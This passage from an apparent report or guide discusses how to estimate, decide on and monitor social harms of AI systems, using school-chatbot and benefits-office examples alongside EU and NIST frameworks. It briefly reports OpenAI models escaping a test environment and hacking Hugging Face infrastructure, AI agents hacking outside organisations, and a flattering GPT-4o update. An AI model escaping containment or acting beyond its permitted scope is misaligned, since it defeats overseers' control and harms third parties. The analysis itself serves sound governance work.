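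Numbers are useful for estimating how often a harm happens, how many people it affects and how long it lasts, as long as outsiders can see the inputs. They can't settle how much a wrong matters, or whether a benefit to one group justifies a wrong to another. Critics of quantification are right not to answer those questions with numbers, but they go too far if they reject counting altogether, because refusing to estimate evictions, for example, does nothing for the families who lose their homes.

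### Reporting an estimate honestly

The GPAI Code requires companies to explain to the EU's AI Office their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use a model. It doesn't prescribe a layout. The benefits office could report its estimates like this:

| Harm | Estimate | Basis | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants reviewed although their payments were correct | 870 to 930 a year, if the tool chooses no better than staff do | 400 past reviews, of which 40 found an overpayment | Good for past reviews; none yet for the tool |
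| Families who lose their homes after a suspension | 0.4 to 8 a year | Office records for suspensions; an adviser's judgement for evictions | Fair for suspensions, weak for evictions |
| People who stop claiming | No number; probably some | Accounts from two food banks | Very weak |

The last row matters as much as the others. Without it, readers would assume the table was complete, and they would trust an invented figure in that row as much as the one based on 400 reviews.

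An office should record the strength of the evidence in its own column because a range can't show it. An estimate of 50% can come from 10,000 trials or from a guess. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rates its confidence separately from likelihood, based on how much evidence there is and how much experts agree. The office can do the same in a few words, and should add who disagreed and why.

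A range also needs a definition, because "0.4 to 8" could mean the lowest and highest values anyone proposed or a range that the office is 90% sure contains the true value. A reader who confuses the two will misjudge the risk. Rounding "1.79 evictions" to "about 2" also helps when the inputs are guesses, because the extra digits suggest precision that the estimate doesn't have.

Finally, the office should not add different kinds of harm into a single total. Suppose one version of its rules would cause 4 evictions and 100 late payments a year, and another would cause 1 eviction and 700 late payments. If the office counts an eviction as 100 times as bad as a late payment, the totals are 500 and 800, and the first version looks better. If it counts an eviction as 300 times as bad, the totals are 1,300 and 1,000, and the second looks better. The evidence is the same in both cases, so the choice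 depends on the weight somebody picked. The office should report evictions and late payments separately, and let the people who make the decision justify the trade-off under their own names.

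## Deciding on release while the risk is uncertain

Suppose the school chatbot company has described the setting, consulted pupils and counsellors, run its tests and written down a rough range for each harm. It still doesn't know whether pupils will lose the habit of settling their own quarrels, and the launch date is 1 February 2027. The company could wait for better evidence, but most of that evidence can come only from pupils who use the product.

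David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time they know the effects, change has become slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his line that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Writers now call this problem Collingridge's dilemma. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies it to generative AI, many of whose risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

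In early 2027 the company could take an afternoon to remove the feature that writes pupils' replies. Five years later, schools may have cut their counsellors' hours because pupils use the chatbot instead, and removing it would leave those pupils with nobody to ask.

Collingridge thought people could manage the dilemma. He mainly advised them to prefer decisions they can correct quickly and cheaply, because people will often be wrong. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), explain that he distrusted technologies with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle. He also recommended keeping several options in use and choosing those with low fixed costs when nobody knows what a mistake would cost. A school could follow this advice by signing a one-year contract and keeping its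 counsellors, though it would probably pay more per pupil.

Collingridge's advice is harder to apply to software than it seems. A company can withdraw software overnight, but changes in people's habits and the loss of an institution's staff can be hard to reverse. Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge did not explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how to give those people real influence over it.

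### What the EU code requires before release

An acceptance criterion is a predetermined rule for deciding whether a risk is low enough to proceed. Measure 4.1 of the GPAI Code requires companies to set such criteria for every systemic risk they identify and to explain why following them would keep the risk acceptable.

By default, companies set a series of risk tiers. The European Commission's text requires them to define the tiers by what a model can do, though they may add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. For cyberattacks, a tier might be the ability to break into a small firm's network without human help. Companies must also describe the safeguards they would need at each tier.

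The company can use "other appropriate" criteria for a risk only if tiers do not suit that risk and it is not one of the four specified risks.

The Code probably wouldn't bind the chatbot company, but the company could borrow the idea of setting other criteria. For the pupils' quarrels, it might decide to release the chatbot only if:

- it has surveyed pupils at schools with and without the chatbot, so that it can detect a change;
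- the head of youth safety can switch off the writing of replies within a day;
- two counsellors whom the company does not pay have reviewed its plans and published their opinion;
- no more than 20,000 pupils will use the chatbot before the first review.

These conditions don't measure the harm, but an outsider could check whether the company had met each of them.

Companies must also apply a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests miss some of its abilities, or people get around its safeguards. Suppose a company will accept a model that raises the share of bad choices in a savings experiment by at most 10 percentage points. If its past experiments gave results up to 4 points too low, it should set the limit for the measured increase at 6 points. For a harm that can't be quantified, the margin has to take another form, such as a smaller first group of users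 or an earlier review.

Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must add safeguards and then assess the risks again before going ahead. It can also withhold, restrict or recall the model as necessary.

This rule's weakness is that the company itself defines "acceptable". A company with a lenient criterion could release almost anything, provided it could defend the criterion to the EU's AI Office. Measure 7.2 makes this somewhat harder, because the company must report its reasons for proceeding and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. The chatbot company could write, for example, that its reasons assume an average use of 10 minutes a day and would no longer hold at 30. It would then have to reconsider the release if pupils used the chatbot much more than it expected,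 even without proof of harm.

### NIST on tolerance and on when to stop

NIST's AI RMF does not set an acceptable level of risk. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. It advises organisations to follow the rules of their sector and, where none exist, to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves.

This definition works well for a firm that risks its own money. But the benefits office saves money while claimants risk losing their homes, so the office's readiness to accept the risk is a poor guide to whether the risk is fair. NIST recognises that residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, falls directly on users and affected communities, and recommends documenting it so that users know about it. Knowing about the risk helps someone who can choose another chatbot, but it does little for a claimant who has nowhere else to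 apply.

NIST also advises organisations to stop developing and using a system if its risks are unacceptable, for example because significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or there is a risk of catastrophe. They should stop "in a safe manner" and not resume until they can manage the risks. A slow harm, such as pupils losing the habit of talking to each other, may never seem to justify stopping because it doesn't happen on any particular day. The chatbot company should therefore write a stopping rule before the launch, when it has no sales to lose.

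Shutting down a system safely also takes planning. If a benefits office switches off its ranking tool, it needs staff who can still choose files without it. The maker of a companion chatbot may need to warn users weeks ahead, because some will grieve the shutdown as they would a death.

### The precautionary principle

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. The declaration states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, goes further. It recommends precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

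The GPAI Code's recitals endorse the precautionary principle, but the only practical consequence they draw from it is that companies should take account of current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. For instance, if the number of pupils using chatbots is doubling every year, a company should consider what would happen if most pupils used one. The recitals do not shift the burden of proof or tell a company to withhold a model whose effects are unknown.

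The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the most influential objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argued that the strong version of the principle rules out every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. If the company withholds its chatbot, a pupil who would have asked it for help at two in the morning may ask nobody. A strict reading of the principle would therefore forbid both releasing the chatbot and withholding it. Sunstein thought the principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice the losses a new technology might cause more readily than the benefits they would forgo without it.

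The objection has practical force. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check for fear of discrimination, it went back to biased caseworkers.

Defenders of the principle reply that the Rio version escapes the objection, since it only prevents people from using uncertainty as an excuse. Critics call that version trivial because no reasonable person demands complete certainty. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* recounts that regulators often disregarded possible harms from substances such as asbestos until there was scientific proof, when it was often too late to prevent severe damage. A company that answers every worry about teenagers with "there is no proof" is making a similar demand for proof.

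Some defenders of the precautionary principle would apply it only to threats supported by a minimum amount of evidence. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), answers that the principle still contradicts itself whenever a precaution's side effects meet the same threshold, because it then rules out the precaution too. He also rejects the suggestion that people should consider only the danger a precaution is meant to prevent. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics before an operation to prevent infection, for example, has no good reason to ignore the risk of breeding resistant bacteria.

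Steel thinks the best reply is proportionality, which means matching the precaution to the threat, though he says its defenders need to develop the idea further. A company usually has options between a ban and an unrestricted launch. For example, it could release the chatbot without the feature that writes replies, which would reduce the risk to friendships and still let pupils ask it questions at night.

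The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a more exact rule based on maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He would use it only if nobody has reliable probabilities, people care little about the gains they would give up, the other options could lead to an unacceptable outcome, and the threat is realistic. Steel and Sunstein both object that these conditions make the decision too easy, because real precautions usually require giving up something people care about.

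Sunstein has since become more sympathetic to precaution. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. He concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against a catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. His two questions are also useful for harms smaller than a catastrophe, as most social harms of a school chatbot would be.

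### A decision table

The following table applies these ideas to the chatbot. The company can release it to every school, release it in stages or withhold it, and the chatbot will turn out either harmless or harmful. The payoffs are invented and combine the benefits and harms to everyone on a single scale.

| | If harmless | If harmful | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | +100 | −300 | −300 | 300 |
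| Staged release | +40 | −10 | −10 | 60 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If the company knew the chance of harm, *p*, it could calculate the expected value of each option, which is the average payoff weighted by probability:

full release: 100(1 − *p*) − 300*p* = 100 − 400*p*

staged release: 40(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 40 − 50*p*

withholding: 0.

Full release has the highest expected value when 100 − 400*p* exceeds 40 − 50*p*, which happens when *p* is below 60/350, or about 17%. Staged release is best from there up to 80%, and withholding is best above 80%.

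These break-even points are useful even if the company has only a range of estimates for the chance of harm. If its experts put the chance anywhere between 20% and 60%, it should release in stages and does not need to agree on an exact figure. But if five experts say 2% and four say 30%, the company would choose full release based on their average of about 14%, and a staged release based on the higher estimate.

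Without any probabilities, the company could use maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case. This favours withholding, whose worst payoff is 0. The company could also use minimax regret, which picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is the difference between an option's payoff and the best payoff available in the same circumstances. If the chatbot is harmless, withholding it forgoes 100 points and staged release forgoes 60. If it is harmful, full release is 300 points worse than withholding and staged release is 10 points worse. The largest regrets are therefore 300 for full release, 60 for staged release and 100 for withholding, so minimax regret favours staged release.

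Philosophers have defended both rules as interpretations of the precautionary principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sven Ove Hansson prefers maximin because precaution means avoiding the worst case, while Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. The answers to Sunstein's two questions favor a staged release here. Compared with full release, it improves the worst case by 290 points and gives up at most 60 points. Withholding the chatbot would improve the worst case by only 10 more points and give up another 40.

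Staged release does well in this example largely because it does only 10 points of damage if the chatbot is harmful. If the first stage did 120 points of damage, the largest regret for staged release would be 120, and withholding would be the minimax regret choice. The company therefore needs good reasons to believe that a small release would do little harm.

### What the table leaves out

The most important thing these totals leave out is who gains and who bears the harm. Suppose full release earns the company 60 points whether or not the chatbot is harmful. Pupils gain 40 points if it is harmless and lose 360 if it is harmful, which gives the same totals of +100 and −300. If the company would earn only 15 points from a staged release and nothing from withholding, full release is its most profitable choice even when harm is certain. A regulator, a liability rule or a school with the power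 to refuse is therefore needed to make the company take the pupils' losses into account.

The totals also don't show how the effects differ among pupils. A chatbot might help 95 confident pupils a little and cause five isolated ones to lose their only friends. Adding up the points treats this as a fair exchange if the gains are large enough, but the isolated pupils never agreed to it.

Some people would refuse to put benefits and harms on a common scale. The economist Kim Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, uses the term "protected values" for things that people refuse to trade against anything else. A parent who believes that no software should advise children about friendship has such a value, and no benefit from homework help would change her mind. The company can record her objection but can't include it when it adds up benefits and harms.

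The table also ignores what the company might learn. Suppose the first stage reliably shows whether the chatbot is harmful, and the company then releases it everywhere if it is harmless. The delay reduces the total benefit from 100 points to 90. Staging now has an expected value of 90 − 100*p*, and full release is better only if the chance of harm is below about 3%, compared with 17% before. But if the company learns nothing from the first stage and expands anyway, staging only postpones the 300-point loss from a harmful chatbot.

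### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives access to a small group first and widens it as evidence comes in. The Code lists this among its examples of safety measures. A company can limit access to vetted users, expand it in response to monitoring, or initially keep the model's parameters private. (The parameters are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run a copy.)

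OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it published four versions of increasing size between February and November and looked for misuse between releases. In August, before OpenAI had released the largest version, two graduate students published their own copy of it. A developer can control the pace of release only while nobody else can build the same model, and it cannot take back parameters that people have already downloaded.

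The stages should differ in ways that let the developer learn something new each time. The chatbot company might plan these:

| Stage | Who uses it | What the company needs to learn | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 pupils at two schools, for four weeks | Whether pupils use it for quarrels at all, and what it tells them | Advice that the counsellors consider dangerous |
| 2 | 2,000 pupils at ten schools, for a term | Whether fewer pupils talk to their friend first | A fall of at least 10 percentage points compared with similar schools |
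| 3 | All 20,000 secondary pupils in one city, for a school year | What happens when nearly everyone in a friendship group has it | The same fall, or a rise in pupils who report having no close friend |
| 4 | Schools across the country | Whether the earlier results hold | The stopping rule in the risk register |

The last column matters because a company that hasn't decided what would make it stop will probably continue by default. OpenAI's A/B test of its sycophantic GPT‑4o update was a kind of release stage, but it included no measure of flattery that could have led the company to stop the launch.

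A calculation can help a developer choose the size of each stage. If *n* people use a product and none of them suffers a certain harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no cases. After a stage with 2,000 pupils and no cases, the rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. At that rate, an immediate full release in a country with 3 million secondary pupils would harm about 4,500 of them, while a stage of 20,000 pupils would harm about 30.

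If the company makes each stage ten times as large as the last and sees no cases, the figure stays at 30 at every stage. It must then decide whether it would accept 30 cases of that harm. Thirty pupils falling out with a friend might be tolerable, but 30 injuring themselves would not be, so the company should expand more slowly when the harm is more serious.

Regulators can organise something similar through a sandbox, in which a firm tries out a product under supervision for a limited time and at a limited scale. Kaivanto justifies this by comparing the expected loss from blocking a harmless product with the expected loss from allowing a harmful one. Under Kaivanto's model, the regulator should block the product if the first loss is much smaller than the second, allow it if the first is much larger, and otherwise wait and monitor. A sandbox limits the possible damage enough to bring a product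 into this last category.

### Harms that a small stage cannot reveal

The calculation of stage sizes assumes that the risk to each person stays the same as the number of users grows. For harms of scale, this is false. Take again the town with ten employers, each of whom wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten. Suppose that the employers switch one by one to the same screening program, which always makes the same mistakes, while the others go on making independent ones. The chance that every employer rejects a given good applicant is

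0.1 to the power (11 − *k*),

where *k* is the number of employers that use the program.

| Employers using the program | Good applicants whom every employer rejects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 5 | 1 in a million |
| 8 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 9 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 |

A careful regulator could watch the program spread to half the town's employers and find no one shut out of work. Nearly all the harm occurs when the last two employers adopt the program, which is also when it is most entrenched. Good results from the early stages would be accurate, but the regulator could learn almost nothing from them about the last stage.

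One remedy is to release the system to all its intended users in a small area at an early stage. The third stage of the plan therefore covers every school in one city, so the company can see what happens when all of a pupil's friends have the chatbot too. It could not learn this from the same number of pupils scattered across the country. The company still can't learn from one city how national exams or the job market would change.

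Another remedy is to limit how far any one product spreads. If at least two of the ten employers kept their own methods, no more than about one good applicant in 1,000 would be shut out. This follows Collingridge's advice to keep several options in use. Such a limit makes the employers somewhat less efficient, and a seller has no reason to propose it, so a regulator or the employers would have to.

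Slow harms are difficult for a different reason. A school year is too short to show whether pupils become adults who avoid disagreement, and few companies would wait ten years between stages. In Kaivanto's model, the case for waiting depends on how well the available science distinguishes harmful products from harmless ones. If it can't distinguish them at all, the middle range disappears and all that matters is how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other. Kaivanto discusses this for a public that has lost trust in science, but it should also apply to a harm with no metric. A company that cannot recognise the harm, even through a proxy, cannot justify a staged release by what it will learn, though it can still justify one by the smaller number of people exposed.

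### Ruling out some uses in advance

Lawmakers can avoid part of the problem by banning a use outright. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited several practices, including:

- scoring people on their social behaviour or personal traits, if this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
- predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
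- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty to that effect.

A ban is well suited to ethical harms that nobody can measure. If the chatbot company wanted to use pupils' cameras to detect who looked sad in class, no one would have to estimate the loss of dignity or privacy, because the practice is illegal. The ban also applies to the company's competitors, so it loses no sales to a less scrupulous rival by complying.

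However, a ban can cover one product but not a similar one. The ban on inferring emotions covers only systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that infers sadness from a pupil's typed messages, even though the chatbot may gather more information about her. The ban on manipulation also raises the measurement problem again, because it applies only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An authority that can't measure how a chatbot affects friendships would struggle to use this ban.

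A ban can also be a mistake, and it prevents people from gathering the evidence that would show it. That is a good reason to reserve bans for uses that would be wrong even if they worked perfectly, such as scoring citizens on their general behaviour. A limited trial makes more sense for a tutoring app that might widen the gap between rich and poor pupils, because the objection would disappear if the gap did not grow.

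### Why organisations abandon AI projects

Organisations can also decide for themselves not to build a system, or to abandon one. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied the reasons for these decisions. They found 91 cases of abandonment in a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies. They also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and five that had continued but that the practitioners thought should have stopped.

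| | Incident database | Practitioner survey |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 91 | 17 |
| Ethical concerns played a part | 81 | 3 |
| Technical or data problems played a part | About a quarter | 14 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise played a part | 4 | 9 |
| Legal concerns played a part | About 40% | 1 |

The contrast is partly due to how Chappidi and Singh found the cases. The database collects controversies, so ethical concerns dominate, and 77 of its 91 systems were already in use when their owners abandoned them. The survey is small, and its participants came through professional networks. Still, it suggests that before a launch, when stopping is cheapest, organisations more often stop because a project is failing than because it might hurt someone.

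Harms without a metric are worrying because a harmful product can still work well and make money. Most of the practitioners reported no specific process for deciding whether to go ahead. In one project that continued, a practitioner had warned about a model's false statements, but the client wanted an AI solution first.

Difficulty with measurement can be a good reason to stop a project early. One team in the survey abandoned a tool for identifying high-risk labour operations while still defining the problem, partly because it had trouble establishing which operations were really at fault. The developers of a program to predict criminality abandoned it only after they had built it, although it too could not measure what it was supposed to predict. A benefits office could ask at the start whether it has any reliable record of who was overpaid. If it has none, it could avoid paying for a tool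 that learns from caseworkers' suspicions.

Chappidi and Singh suggest that advocates of responsible AI should talk about costs as well as ethics. A manager unmoved by a possible loss of trust may respond to the cost of a lawsuit or of withdrawing a product after a public outcry. This could work for harms that lead to lawsuits or outcries, but it would do less for people who stop claiming benefits without telling anyone.

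Abandoned projects also tend to come back. Malta halted a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. The recruitment company HireVue dropped facial analysis from its screening software but kept the software. Reviving a project can be reasonable if the fault is gone, so Chappidi and Singh recommend writing down the conditions for doing so. If the chatbot company decides to leave out the feature that writes pupils' replies, it could record that it will reconsider only once there is a sound test of how teenagers handle conflict and the counsellors who raised the concern have seen the results. Otherwise, a new manager who finds the finished code two years later may see no reason to leave it off.

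## Watching for harm after release

If the company releases the school chatbot, it can start looking for effects it could only guess at before the launch. Post-deployment monitoring (called "post-market monitoring" in EU texts) means gathering evidence on a system's effects while people use it. It can range from a complaints inbox to a ten-year study of wages, but either can miss important harms if nobody decides beforehand what to look for.

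### What the frameworks require

Under Measure 3.1 of the AI RMF, an organisation assigns staff and methods to track known, unanticipated and emerging risks, based partly on how the system performs in use. Under Measure 3.3, it should also include problem reports and appeals in the metrics it uses to evaluate the system. A benefits office that answers every appeal but never counts how many succeed would fall short of Measure 3.3.

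In NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, Manage 2.3 calls for a procedure to respond to previously unknown risks, and Manage 4.1 calls for a monitoring plan that covers appeals, incidents, recovery and the system's retirement. The framework also asks organisations to tell affected communities about incidents and errors. All of this is voluntary, and none of it specifies what result should lead an organisation to act.

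The GPAI Code is more demanding. Measure 3.5 requires companies to gather information after release that could show a risk is no longer acceptable. The European Commission lists 11 example methods, including anonymous reporting channels, regular talks with affected people, privacy-preserving analysis of conversations and support for outside research. Companies must take the list into account but don't have to use every method. The information can concern a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", so a company could perhaps comply by studying mainly what its model can do.

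Companies must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. These rules protect researchers, but they give access only to the model, not to records of how people use it. For example, an evaluator could test whether the model will write an apology for a teenager, but couldn't find out how many teenagers ask it to.

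If monitoring undermines a company's reasons for thinking a risk is acceptable, the company must update its report to the EU's AI Office "within a reasonable amount of time". Even without such findings, it must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems. Article 72 requires their providers to have a monitoring plan, mainly to check that the system still complies with the Act, which is narrower than finding out how the system affects people. The 2026 amendment replaced a binding template for these plans, due in February 2026, with guidance due by September 2027. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities or, in some cases, to the AI Office.

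| What happened | Deadline for high-risk systems under the AI Act | Deadline for models under the GPAI Code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

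These are the latest permitted dates, counted from when the company becomes aware of the incident or of its model's part in it. A company that does not look for harm may therefore never face a deadline. The Code reduces this problem by requiring companies to review police and media reports, social media, research and incident databases.

The amendments set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not postpone the reporting duty in Article 73, which has applied since August 2026. But the duty will probably have little effect before December 2027, because the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until then.

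### Social harms that are not incidents

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms in the table, except the cybersecurity breach. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, such as a misclassification, downtime or a significant drop in accuracy. A recruitment system that rejects candidates because of their ethnicity would clearly count.

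However, a family could lose its home because the office suspends payments after 14 days, even if the benefits tool ranks claimants exactly as its developer promised. There may then be no incident to report, because the tool performed as expected. The office might not have to report 100 false accusations of fraud either, because under the draft guidance a breach of fundamental rights counts only if it is significant and on a large scale. The Commission reasons that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. That is sensible for an authority with few staff, but 100 small offices could each wrong 100 people without any office filing a report.

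Harm to a community is also missing from the Act's list. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) includes it in its definition of an AI incident, alongside harm to property and the environment. The Act covers collective interests, such as the functioning of democratic institutions, only where it sets a shorter reporting deadline for "widespread infringements". That deadline applies only to infringements that already qualify as serious incidents, and a slow loss of trust in local news probably never would.

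Proof of cause creates another gap. Under the draft guidance, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not, or would probably not, have occurred without it. Imagine that 100 out of 10,000 teenagers would develop depression in a given year anyway, and that using a certain AI system raises the number to 150. For any one of the 150, the chance that the system made the difference is

50 / 150 = 1/3.

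If an authority counted only cases that the system had more likely than not caused, it would count none of the 150, even though the system had made 50 young people ill. The system would have to more than double the rate of depression before any case qualified. Reporting based on individual incidents can therefore miss a harm that is obvious in the totals.

Article 73 does not cover many products. The Act's list of high-risk uses in education covers admissions, evaluating learning, choosing a pupil's level and detecting cheating, so a chatbot that gives advice about friends is probably not high-risk.

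It can be unclear whether the law covers even a dramatic AI incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this under the AI Act but that similar incidents in future may not be reportable. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. If lawyers can disagree about how the rules apply to a single break-in, they are unlikely to find them clear for harm that builds up over years.

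### What each method can see

An organisation that wants to detect social harm has to look beyond reportable incidents. It needs more than one method, because each one misses different people.

| Method | What it can reveal | Whom or what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and appeals | Specific errors, in the words of those affected | People who don't know that AI was involved, or who have given up |
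| Incident databases | Kinds of harm that have already happened elsewhere | Harms that nobody reported, and how common any harm is |
| Privacy-preserving analysis of conversations | Patterns across millions of users | What people do afterwards, and everyone who doesn't use the product |
| Field tests | How people use a system for a realistic task | Long-term effects and effects on institutions |
| Surveys | Feelings, habits and the experience of non-users | Changes that people do not notice or will not admit |
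| Studies by outside researchers | Effects on jobs, schools or health, including among non-users | Often, who used which AI system and when |

Complaints are easy to collect, but they are an unreliable measure of how many decisions were wrong. Suppose the benefits office suspends 150 claimants in a year, 30 appeal and 24 win. The office can't assume that 80% of all its suspensions were wrong, because people with a strong case may be more likely to appeal. Nor can it assume that only those 24 were wrong, because people in the worst trouble may be less able to appeal. The office could find out more by reopening the files of 40 people chosen at random from the 120 who did not appeal. If 10 of those suspensions were wrong, it could estimate that about 30 of the 120 were wrong, in addition to the 24 it already knew about.

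The number of complaints can also change when the amount of harm has not. Complaints will rise if the chatbot company adds a large "report a problem" button, and fall if claimants decide that appeals are pointless.

Incident databases are most useful for finding harms that a team had not thought of. A team can't use them to estimate how often a harm occurs, because they depend heavily on journalists, who are more likely to write about a chatbot that insults a customer than about a thousand people who stopped applying for benefits.

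### Studying millions of conversations

A chatbot company can look for evidence of harm in its users' conversations, which hardly anyone else can see. Having employees read them would be slow and would invade users' privacy, so companies have developed automated methods. In Anthropic's system, Clio, an AI model writes a short summary of each conversation that leaves out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title, such as "advice on arguments with a friend". Clio discards groups that contain too few people, and analysts see only the rest. OpenAI also uses automated analysis to estimate how many users show signs of distress.

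Three large studies show what such methods can find. For *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), Anthropic searched about 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and found 131,484 (2.9%) in which people sought emotional support, personal advice or company. Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of these conversations, usually for safety reasons, and users tended to sound slightly more positive by the end. This is mildly reassuring, but a user who sounds happier at the end of a conversation may still see less of her friends that month.

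Phang and colleagues analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Most conversations contained few emotional signs, and a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of those signs. An average across all users would hide harm to such a group. If 1% of users became 30 points lonelier on a 100-point scale and nobody else changed, the average would rise by only 0.3 points. Companies therefore need to report results for their heaviest users separately.

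Sharma, McCain and colleagues came closest to measuring an ethical harm in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's own values or lead the user to act against them. The potential for severe harm appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but was much more common when users discussed relationships or lifestyle. Such conversations also became more common over time. Sometimes Claude wrote whole personal messages that users appeared to send word for word, which is very close to what the school counsellor feared.

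In the study, users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. A company that monitored only satisfaction would have taken these ratings as good news, as OpenAI did with its flattering update to GPT‑4o. But the study measured only the potential for harm and did not track what happened afterwards, such as whether sending a message that Claude had written saved a user's friendship or ended it.

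All three studies used data owned by the company whose product they examined, so outsiders can't easily repeat them. The companies deserve credit for publishing some unflattering results, but readers can't know which analyses they chose not to run.

### Field tests and ARIA

Field tests let researchers study fewer people more closely. In 2024, NIST launched its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme to evaluate AI applications through model testing, red teaming and field testing. In model testing, evaluators check whether an application does what its developer claims. In the field tests, researchers study users' conversations with the application and what the users thought of them.

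ARIA's pilot used three low-stakes tasks. Applications had to discuss television programmes without giving away the plot, plan meals for people with particular needs, or help people plan journeys. Plot spoilers are a safe substitute for any information that a system should not reveal. Because every application in a group faces the same task, evaluators can compare them under similar conditions, which they can't do with two companies' complaint records.

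A field test can take place before or after release. Its participants know they are in a study, and a session about dinner can't show whether people forget how to cook. But field tests repeated every year with the same tasks could show how people's behaviour changes as they get used to a product. The chatbot company could do this by asking new groups of pupils each autumn to deal with the same imaginary quarrel, with the chatbot available, and counting how many use it to write their reply.

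### Young people's jobs and the problem of cause

Even excellent data may not reveal whether AI caused a change, for example in youth employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. According to Brookings, the researchers combined such records with measures of how exposed each occupation is to AI.

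One study found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less-exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

A gap of 19% is not the same as a fall of 19%. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, describes an index from this project that sets each group's employment at 100 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. If the less-exposed group stayed at 100, a gap of 19% would put the exposed group at 81. If the less-exposed group grew to 125, the exposed group would be at

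125 × 0.81 ≈ 101,

and would have lost no jobs at all. The harm in that case would be jobs that never appeared, and nobody can interview the people who would have held them.

#### Other possible causes

Critics challenged the first version of the study as soon as it came out in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). One difficulty is that US interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies began to cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, so ChatGPT arrived during a slowdown in the jobs most exposed to AI. Remote work is another possible cause. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reports research finding that working from home makes employers less keen to hire young people. Many of the occupations most exposed to AI are desk jobs that people can do from home.

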